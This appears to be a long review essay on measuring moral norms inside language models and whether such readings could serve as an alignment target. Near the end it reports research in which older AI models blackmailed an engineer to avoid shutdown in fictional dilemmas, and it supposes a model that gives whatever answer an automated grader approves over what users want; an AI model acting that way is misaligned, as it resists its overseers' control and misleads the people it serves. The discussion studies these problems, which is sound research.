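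Some opinions get into print because they are respectable. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, among other books, to teach Talkie to hold a conversation. An etiquette manual is good evidence of what its author thought readers should do, but weaker evidence of what they did or wanted. Underwood and colleagues suggest measuring the probability a model assigns to advice from a 1910 conduct book in different genres, because behaviour that was officially disreputable may already have been normal in fiction. They don't think any model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

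Finally, developers filter the text. To remove scanning errors, Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with a high proportion of capital letters or symbols, but such a rule could also remove a political handbill printed in capitals. A filter that blocks web pages containing slurs would also remove essays by people describing the abuse they had received.

### The moral direction in five languages

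If models learn norms from text, models trained on different languages might learn different norms. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, tested this by translating the verbs and questions used to compute BERT's moral direction into four other languages. They computed the direction in XLM-R, a single model that handles all five languages, and in a separate model for each language. The table shows how scores along each direction correlate with the ratings that online participants gave in the BERT study.

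| | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Separate models | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

These figures show that the method works outside English, but they provide little evidence about cultural differences. The team compared every language with the same ratings, none of which were collected specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. Most of the phrases also described acts that people judge similarly everywhere. In addition, the team first had to train the models to represent whole sentences, using translations of the same English examples. Without that training, XLM-R's correlations ranged from -0.30 to 0.10. Some of the agreement between languages may therefore come from the shared examples.

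English appeared to influence the other languages in XLM-R. German and English scores had a correlation of 0.95 within XLM-R, but only 0.89 between the separate German and English models. The team also looked at an existing version of XLM-R trained to give a sentence and its translations similar vectors. Its scores matched across languages more closely than any model's scores matched people's, so this training had probably erased any cultural differences.

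Large differences between languages were often just mistakes. XLM-R gave the German phrase "Pures Gift" ("pure poison") a score of 0.65, probably because "Gift" looks like the English word for a present. The separate German model gave the phrase -0.61. XLM-R also scored "I'll strangle you!" at 0.90 in German, for no obvious reason.

Hämmerl and colleagues then scored statements from a questionnaire about the five moral foundations and compared the results with answers from people in Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. None of the models reproduced the average human pattern. The human data also complicated the comparison, because answers from the three Western countries seemed to vary more within each country than between countries, though most of the respondents were educated and left-leaning.

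Studies of models' answers have also found differences between languages. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), models' choices in moral dilemmas depended on the language of the prompt and sometimes deviated strongly from people's. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) concludes from such differences that models don't impose English norms on other languages. That conclusion goes too far if it means that models answer in each language according to its speakers' norms, because a model can answer differently in Arabic and English without either answer matching what speakers of that language think.

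### Estimating national norms

Another approach is to ask an English-language model about many countries and compare the results with a survey. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, used the World Values Survey, in which people from 55 countries said how justifiable they found 19 things, such as divorce and political violence. The researchers gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence, such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is", and compared the probabilities of opposite endings:

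score = log P(approving ending) − log P(disapproving ending)

If "right" has a probability of 0.02 and "wrong" 0.01, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers averaged the scores from five pairs of endings. This method uses the model's output probabilities, not its activations.

GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.41 with the survey, compared with 0.85 for the phrases English speakers rated in the BERT study. Part of the gap arises because the survey covers more divisive topics. But even 0.41 may overstate how well GPT-3 captured the values of individual countries, because the figure combines all topics and countries. A model that gave every country the same scores could still get a positive correlation by rating theft as worse than divorce, as most people do.

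GPT-3's estimates were more accurate for rich Western countries than for others. Elsewhere, they overstated people's reported acceptance of wife-beating, political violence and the death penalty. Ramezani and Xu couldn't tell whether GPT-3 was trained on too little text about these countries' norms or on text written by outsiders. The corpus could contain both an American's description of Egyptian morals and an Egyptian's, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

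GPT-3 also wrongly estimated that countries disagree more about stealing than about abortion. Reporting bias could explain this. If hardly anyone writes that stealing is wrong in a particular country, the model has little text to learn from, and its estimates may vary at random from one country to the next.

Training GPT-2, an older and smaller model, on the survey raised its correlation with the survey from 0.27 to 0.83 on combinations of country and topic that the researchers had held back. On entirely new topics, the correlation reached only 0.51. The training also lowered GPT-2's correlation with the English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to about 0.71. The model's agreement with the survey is no longer independent evidence after this training, just as with an axis fitted to ratings.

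In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on about 20 models. The correlations with the World Values Survey ranged from -0.41 for a small Qwen model to 0.54 for GPT-3.5, with GPT-4o at 0.50. Size alone doesn't explain which models did well, since Gemma reached 0.44 with 9 billion parameters and Llama 2 got -0.33 with 70 billion. The team couldn't get probabilities from the OpenAI chat models and asked them for ratings directly, so those models' results aren't comparable with those of the open models.

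The team's handling of missing answers may also have distorted the results. The survey's scale runs from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and the team recorded missing answers as 0 before averaging. A missing answer therefore counted as stronger condemnation than "never justifiable". If 20% of a country's respondents skipped a question and the rest averaged 5, the country's score would fall to 4. People may be especially likely to skip questions about taboo subjects. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

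### A map of answers in 25 languages

UniVaR is a tool for comparing the values in models' answers without choosing a few dimensions in advance. To build it, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (*High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, 2025) started from 87 values in existing theories and surveys. They had language models write questions about these values, such as whether one should put one's own needs or the community's first. They asked 15 models the questions in up to 25 languages, which gave 127 combinations of model and language, and translated all the answers into English.

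UniVaR is a separate network that converts these translated answers into vectors. The team trained it to give similar vectors to answers from the same model in the same language, and different vectors to other answers. It doesn't use the activations of the models it compares. For answers to new questions, UniVaR's vectors identified the right combination of model and language 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing and 4% for the best ordinary text embedding. For questions unrelated to values, such as programming tasks, accuracy fell below 3%. The vectors therefore don't depend mainly on general writing style, although translated opinions may carry more traces of the original language than translated computer code does.

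On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, Chinese, Japanese and Korean answers fell close together, as did German, French and Spanish ones. Indonesian and Malay were near Arabic, an unrelated language with which they share an Islamic heritage. English was some distance from the other European languages. The team notes that this resembles a well-known cultural map based on the World Values Survey, but compared the two maps only by eye.

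The training treated every combination of model and language as having its own values and pushed these combinations apart, which partly explains why the languages are separated. It didn't specify which languages would be neighbours, so those placements are more informative. To test whether the map reflects people's values, one could compare UniVaR's distances between languages with the distances between countries in the survey and see if they correlate.

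### Many perspectives in one model

These tests use the name of a country or a language to pick out one population from a model that learned from many. Sociologists who used word embeddings didn't need to do this. As Nelson and Einhorn put it, "The corpus was the perspective." Nelson trained an embedding on nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. In it, Black and white women were both closer than men to words for domestic life, but Black women were closer to the economy and white women to high culture. The result was about a known society, and a historian could check it against the narratives.

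Large language models merge many perspectives and have none of their own. Nelson and Einhorn think this could get worse as models improve, because of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and others proposed in 2024. It holds that capable models converge on similar internal representations of the world even when their designs and training data differ. The proposed reasons are that each additional task or document rules out some representations, larger models are better at finding the ones that remain, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions.

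The hypothesis could be true without models losing the perspectives of different groups. An accurate representation of the world would include the fact that people disagree about euthanasia, and which groups tend to take each side. Models could converge on the same description of that disagreement. The models would still have no standpoint of their own, so a researcher would have to specify whose view to look for.

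The evidence that models' output lacks variety is more direct. Nelson and Einhorn review studies in which models answered surveys, took part in experiments or wrote freely, and report that the responses consistently fell within a narrower range than people's. This happened even when the prompt described a particular person. But such studies measure what models write, and post-training can make a model's answers more uniform than its internal representations. A model that always gives a moderate answer about immigration may still represent the arguments of both sides.

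### An average that nobody holds

Averaging survey answers can also hide the variety of views within a country. Mohammadi and colleagues used a second survey, in which people could call something morally acceptable, unacceptable or not a moral issue. They coded these answers as 1, -1 and 0, then averaged them for each country. Suppose 50 people in one country say drinking alcohol is acceptable and 50 say it is unacceptable. The average is (50 × 1 + 50 × -1) ÷ 100 = 0, although nobody there said drinking isn't a moral issue. If all 100 people in another country say it isn't a moral issue, the average is also 0. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge that averaging reduces a whole culture to one point.

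Using the majority's answer instead of the average doesn't solve this. Suppose a population has three groups of equal size:

| | Divorce | Gambling | Eating meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Accepts | Accepts | Condemns |
| Group B | Accepts | Condemns | Accepts |
| Group C | Condemns | Accepts | Accepts |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

A model that learned the majority's view on each question would accept all three, although everyone in the population condemns one of them.

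A single moral direction has the same limitation, because it gives each text only one score. A score near zero for euthanasia could mean that writers are indifferent or that they are divided. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by training a separate probe on each group's ratings, or by training one to predict how much people disagree.

### Steering towards a group

If a large model still represents different perspectives, researchers might recover one by steering. Nelson and Einhorn tested steering on Gemma with a feature related to cats. At a strength of 192, the model's answers were coherent and recognisably cat-themed, but at 300 they broke down. Nelson and Einhorn doubt that social perspectives will be as easy to isolate. Being a nineteenth-century abolitionist involves a network of beliefs and experiences, and it isn't clear that a steering direction could capture it. A direction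 computed from English text also might not work when the prompt is in another language, which *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes as an open question.

A simpler way to get a perspective is to name it in the prompt. Underwood and colleagues tested this with 866 questions based on historical sources. In one, the model had to answer a question about education in India as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. On tasks like this, GPT-5.4 scored 68 out of 100 when the prompt described the right context and 54 when the description came from another question. Even the best model, GPT-5.6, scored only 72, while genuine passages averaged 90.

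The models tended to exaggerate whatever makes the past seem different from today. They put "thee" and "thou" into dialogue where nobody would have used them, and made women excessively pious. Steering could produce the same caricature. A direction computed from text about Victorian women might capture what later writers find distinctive about them, including a piety that many Victorian women didn't share.

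### Models that know only the past

The other remedy is to go back to a bounded corpus. Talkie-1930 is a 13-billion-parameter language model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English from books, newspapers, patents, court cases and other sources. Its developers stopped at the end of 1930 because that is the current cutoff for US copyright, not because a historical period ended then. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a similar project for classical Chinese.

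A cut-off date doesn't give a model a single point of view. When Nelson and Einhorn chatted informally with Talkie, its assumptions and language seemed to come from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries more than from 1930. Underwood and colleagues have since trained a classifier to estimate when a passage was written, and found that the conversational version of Talkie sounded on average about 13 years too modern for the date in the question. GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on text about every decade since 1930, was only 4 years off. The two findings about Talkie are compatible if it tends towards the period in which most of its text was written, which would make it sound old-fashioned for 1930 and too modern for 1850.

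Talkie did better when the researchers measured probabilities instead of having it write. On fill-in-the-blank questions, its base model gave the genuine historical answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time. A model of the same design that Levine and colleagues had trained on modern web text did so 18.2% of the time. This test is more relevant to measuring values than the writing test, because reading a model's activations also depends on how the model processes a given text, not on how well it writes.

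Later text can still leak into a bounded model. Talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a publication that began before 1913 and ran for decades, which the library had catalogued under its starting date. Such leaks seem to be rare, since the historical models they tested could describe fewer than 1% of events after the models' cut-offs. But they warn that leaked social values would be much harder to detect than leaked facts. Disapproval of segregation in a model's output, unlike a mention of the Civil Rights Act, could have come from a writer of 1910.

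Post-training can also bring in modern values. Levine and colleagues had Claude, a current model, judge Talkie's answers during post-training, and they acknowledge that this made Talkie's behaviour less true to the period. Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by post-training TypewriterLM only on answers made of words from a historical passage, plus a short list of common function words. A researcher interested in the values of the period can avoid the effects of both post-training methods by using the base models.

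A researcher could also test how much a moral direction depends on the corpus by computing it from the same phrases in the base models of Talkie and its modern counterpart. The two models have the same design and used the same amount of computing for training, so if the results differed for divorce or obedience to parents, the training text would be the likely cause. But the difference might come from scanning errors or the choice of what to preserve, rather than from a change in what people believed.

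## Could such readings help to set an alignment target?

Suppose a researcher has found a direction that accurately tracks what a known group of people approves of. A developer deciding what an AI system should aim for could use that reading in several ways, and an error in the reading would do far more harm in some of these uses than in others.

| Use | What the reading contributes | What happens if it is wrong |
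|---|---|---|
| Source of hypotheses | A question to put to people | Someone wastes time checking it |
| Audit of training data or reward models | A warning that raters or models favour something unexpected | A developer misses a fault, or corrects one that isn't there |
| Starting point for learning | A sense of which acts resemble each other | The system learns slowly and guesses badly about new cases |
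| The goal itself | The standard by which the system chooses what to do | The system pursues the wrong thing |

### Finding out what raters reward

Developers who train on human ratings often don't know which qualities of an answer earn a high rating. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined seven widely used datasets of choices between alternative answers. They turned each answer into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model and subtracted one answer's vector from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active per pair. GPT-5 described each feature from examples, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding length constant.

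| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | -31 |
| HH-RLHF, from Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | -14 |
| PRISM, conversations on contentious topics | Won't express an opinion | -14 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | -34 |

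The feature in the last row was a poor guide to the raters' values. It suggests that they disliked environmentalism, but 75% of them had described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so the team looked at the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. The feature did reveal a risk, because a reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant. Movva and colleagues recommend treating all their feature descriptions as starting points for this kind of check.

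The finding about refusals held up better. Where the feature was strong, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content. People overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. The researchers reversed the recorded choice in the 1,000 examples where the feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing would give 25% on the safety test. The researchers used the autoencoder to find the examples, but they decided themselves that refusing was right and overruled the people who had voted.

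A developer can also use an audit to find out what a dataset cannot measure, before paying anyone to rate the answers. If both answers in every pair express secular values, no number of raters will reveal a preference for traditional ones. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions, but PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment used one model, told to give answers with diverse values, and its answers differed more in content.

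On average, the features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing at predicting people's choices. Movva and colleagues found over one and a half times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that has a language model propose written principles to explain people's choices. These preferences included the votes against refusals, which the earlier method had missed.

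### What reward models inherit

A reward model is supposed to predict what raters favour, but developers usually build it from an existing language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether it keeps some of that model's leanings. They used ten leading open reward models, built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same data. The one built from Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built from Llama favoured variations of "Freedom".

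To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "friends" and "love"). They asked 54 versions of the question, half of them about the worst thing instead of the greatest. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations, and relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers.

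The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves gave to these words, both before and after post-training. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from small versions of each, with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over roughly the first third of training, but it remained after 77,000 comparisons. Experiments with a second dataset suggested that overcoming the difference takes about 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built from Qwen still differed from the other two after that many. A large gap also remained in a pair that another team had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves the original model's abilities.

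A reward model's scores partly reflect the text its base model learned from, so a developer who treats them as the raters' values will be slightly wrong. An audit can detect this before anyone uses the reward model to train another model. It can't show which of two reward models is closer to the raters' values, because both could be off. Someone would have to ask the raters about love and freedom to find out.

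This audit relied on scores, not activations. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes training autoencoders on the activations of a reward model with 7 billion parameters to find the features that most raise or lower the reward it gives. Such features could reveal, for instance, that a model rewards flattery, even if nobody had thought to test for it.

### Learning from a few examples

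A developer could also use a model only to measure how similar acts are, and let a person supply the values. Suppose a person has scored stealing sweets at 20 out of 100 and returning a lost wallet at 90. The system must then predict the score for keeping extra change a cashier handed over by mistake. If it gives stealing a weight of 0.8 and returning the wallet a weight of 0.2, a weighted average predicts 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34. Another system might group the change with the wallet because both involve money, and use weights of 0.3 and 0.7. It would predict 69, and might therefore keep the change.

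Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like similarities help models learn human values. They wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and had people rate how similar the acts were. People also scored each act from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, and the team averaged 20 ratings per act. They then obtained similarities for the same acts from 16 embedding models and four versions of GPT.

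A simple learning program then used one model's similarities, which stayed fixed. It chose among 25 of the acts for 1,000 steps and received a score close to the human average after each choice. The team tested it on the other 25 acts without further feedback. They correlated how well the program did with how closely each model's similarities matched people's.

| Quality | Correlation with average score on new acts | Correlation with number of bad choices while learning |
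|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Social status | 0.55 | -0.19 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | -0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | -0.12 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | -0.18 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | -0.15 |
| Difficulty | -0.24 | -0.17 |

For nine of the ten qualities, the program chose better among new acts when the similarities it used were more human-like. Difficulty was the exception, perhaps because people differ in what they find hard. In a control experiment that based the similarities on the length of each description, the program made 594 immoral choices while learning about morality, compared with 38 when it used people's similarity ratings.

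Wynn and colleagues also conclude that human-like representations make learning safer, but the last column supports this only in part. Programs with more human-like similarities made slightly more bad choices while learning morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion. The acts all came from one category of moral examples, and the raters were English speakers in the United States. The task was also too easy for the chat models of the time. When nine of them chose acts directly, most averaged less than one immoral choice per run.

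This use is less risky than reading values off a direction, because the person's feedback can correct the model. If the person gives "keeping the change" a score of 15, the system can use that score instead of a guess. The similarities matter most for acts that nobody has given feedback on, where a mistake can go unnoticed until the system acts on it.

### Making the concept the goal

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes using one of a model's internal concepts as the model's goal. The plan is to find the concept that corresponds to the chosen target, find the part of the system that searches for ways to achieve goals, and rewire that search to aim at the concept. He calls this "retargeting the search". It resembles changing the destination in a satnav, which can find a route to anywhere without relearning the map.

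The plan assumes that the model has a usable concept of the target that a researcher can identify, and that the model plans using a general-purpose search that accepts new goals. If both assumptions hold, a developer could directly set the system's goal instead of training it and hoping that it has adopted the intended one. Wentworth considers this the plan's main advantage. He acknowledges that the plan doesn't settle which target is right, and he guesses that "user intention" would be easier to express in a model's internal concepts than "human values". He also doubts that the plan is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

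Several commenters on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* questioned the second assumption. One expected training to favour specialised shortcuts over general search, because shortcuts need less computation. Another gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which relies on shortcuts for judging who is likely to win. Those shortcuts would be useless if it were told to collect as many pawns as possible instead. Wentworth pointed out that people take on all sorts of unfamiliar jobs, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, so they must have some ability to search for ways to achieve a new goal.

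Another objection was that retargeting can't work with weak interpretability tools, because it requires identifying the whole concept and the whole search process. A human overseer can act on partial evidence, such as internal activity related to pathogens when the model should be writing a recipe.

### What optimisation does to an imperfect measure

Even with good tools, a system that optimises a reading will exploit its errors. How much this matters depends on what the errors look like. BERT's moral direction correlated at 0.78 with students' answers, so suppose that a score S and the true value V have the same correlation across all the acts a system could choose. If both follow a standard normal distribution and are jointly normal, the average true value of acts with score s is

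E[V | S = s] = 0.78s

The top 1% of acts by score have an average score of 2.67, so their average true value is 0.78 × 2.67 = 2.08 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect measure would give 2.67, so the imperfect one achieves 78% of the possible gain. This share stays the same however selective the system is. For example, the top one in a million acts would average 3.86 instead of 4.95.

This loss would be acceptable for many purposes, but it depends on large errors being extremely rare. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 99 acts in 100 and wrong by 8 standard deviations for the other one, too high as often as too low. The errors have a variance of 0.01 × 8² = 0.64, so the correlation between score and true value is 1 ÷ √(1 + 0.64) = 0.78, as before. But half a percent of all acts now have scores that are 8 standard deviations too high, and these acts take nearly all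 the top places even though their average true value is zero.

| Acts selected | Perfect measure | Correlation 0.78, normal errors | Correlation 0.78, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.08 | 1.44 |
| Top 0.5% | 2.89 | 2.26 | 0.00 |

With rare large errors, choosing only the top 0.5% is no better than choosing at random. An even stricter cut would help again, but only because all the errors in this example are the same size. When error sizes vary widely, as in heavy-tailed distributions, stricter selection increasingly favours the acts that the measure overrates most. A validation study that reported only the correlation would give 0.78 in both cases, so a developer couldn't tell from it which one applied.

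Searching for inputs with high scores can do even worse, because the search can create inputs that fool the measure. A score along a direction is the activation multiplied by fixed weights, so any input that pushes the activation far enough that way gets a high score, whether or not it describes anything good. Christian and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem when they compared Gemma and Llama by the ratio of the probabilities the two models give each word. Ranking the whole vocabulary this way could give extreme scores to junk that neither model would write. They solved the problem by giving little weight to improbable words. A system with a reading as its goal would have no such safeguard unless someone had anticipated the problem.

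### How reliable are the tools?

Retargeting would require a much better understanding of models than anyone has. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

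According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is more tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The tools are still in demand because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. These uses tolerate some errors because a person can check the evidence and dismiss a false alarm, but nobody would be checking each decision of a system that had a reading as its goal.

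Even a perfect reading of what a model represents about people's wishes wouldn't show that the model acts on them. Suppose training rewards a model whenever an automated grader approves its answer. The model might learn to represent both what its users want and what the grader approves, and give the answer the grader approves whenever the two differ. A developer who found a clear representation of users' wishes in such a model could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model acts on those wishes.

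### Held norms and justified norms

Even if all these technical problems were solved, a developer would still have to ask whether a system should follow the norms people hold. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, distinguish several kinds of alignment target. Some are psychological, such as what people prefer or would prefer if fully informed. Others are procedural, such as the result of a referendum. Normative targets use moral concepts, either directly ("act with compassion") or indirectly ("do whatever the true moral theory requires").

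A reading of a model trained on human writing is evidence about what people think, so it bears mainly on psychological targets. Dale and Saad note that these targets seem relatively easy to work with because social scientists already know how to measure preferences. They warn that this ease doesn't make the targets correct, and the same warning applies to internal readings.

They focus on evolutionary debunking arguments, which they introduce with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were right. Philosophers have used such arguments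 against the desire for retribution, against giving humans priority over other animals, and against morality as a whole.

If one of these arguments is sound, validating a reading doesn't protect against mistakes in the values themselves, just as an accurate reading of slaveholders' letters wouldn't justify slavery. For example, if people give animals too little weight because of evolved loyalty to their own group, a moral direction could reproduce this attitude in every base model and agree with surveys in every country.

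Debunking arguments are very controversial. Some philosophers object that they would also discredit many beliefs that we have no reason to doubt. Others think that moral facts depend on our attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do, so a different evolutionary history would have produced different moral facts. If they are right, evidence about attitudes is more directly relevant to what is right. However, in the version of this view that Dale and Saad take as typical, moral facts depend on the attitudes people would reach through fully informed reflection, and a corpus mostly records the ones they have now.

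According to Dale and Saad, these arguments matter even if they are unsound, because they can reduce how confident we should be in any one moral view. They suggest giving power to a "parliament" of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. A mistake in one outlook would usually lead to inaction, which people can correct later, though inaction could be disastrous in an emergency. Internal readings might help by showing whether the members really differ. Three copies of one model could argue for different moral views and still share a representation that leads them to the same mistake.

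Internal readings could also make it harder for people to contest the values in a model. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of those papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in, which can reduce complex ideas to a choice between two options. They also worry that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges could close off ways to contest a model's values. An annotator can explain a rating or refuse to give one, but the people whose writing went into a corpus don't know that anyone is scoring their norms.

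The best reply is that measured values are only evidence to weigh. If readings and surveys both show that people condemn something a developer plans to allow, the developer has a good reason to find out why. Those people may have noticed a harm the developer missed, or they may be prejudiced. A low score could mean either, so the developer needs to hear their reasons. This reply is convincing when readings are used for hypotheses and audits, where someone weighs the evidence. It doesn't help much when the reading is the goal, because the system then treats the score as final.

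### Constitutions, surveys and deliberation

Developers already have ways of setting targets that include reasons. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have. The announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, calls it the company's "final authority" on how Claude should be. Anyone can quote a sentence from the constitution and argue that it is wrong, which is much harder to do with a list of several thousand weights. But Anthropic decides what goes into the constitution, and public disagreement doesn't oblige the company to change it.

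Training also seems to work better when it includes reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Another model was trained to advise users on their own ethical dilemmas. With three million tokens of this advice, it did as well on the test as a model trained on 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test, and it did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

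Surveys give more people a say, but usually let each person say only a little. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a study from March 2026 in which nearly 81,000 users of its chatbot explained how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear. That is far more people than most surveys reach, but all of them already used the chatbot and chose to take part. People who avoid AI may well want different things from it. A reading from a base model could include some of their views if they had written about them, but no one could tell how much those views influenced the reading.

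In a deliberative assembly, a smaller group hears evidence and discusses a question before deciding. This is slow and expensive, and the result depends on who takes part and what they hear. But an assembly can work out a new norm and explain it, which is an important advantage for new questions, such as when an AI agent should report its own user to the police. Few people have a settled opinion on this, so a survey would record first impressions, and a model trained on existing text would have to extend norms developed for human employees. A reading could suggest which related norms the members should consider, such as confidentiality and the duty to prevent serious harm.

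Once people have chosen a target by one of these methods, readings could help to check whether training has worked. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model trained on documents about the constitution may memorise it without internalising it. A researcher could test for this by computing an honesty direction in the model before and after training, using everyday situations that the documents never mention, such as selling a used car. Steering could then show whether the direction affects what each version does in those situations. If the training had changed only the model's answers to questions about the constitution, it would probably have taught the model little more than to recite the document.
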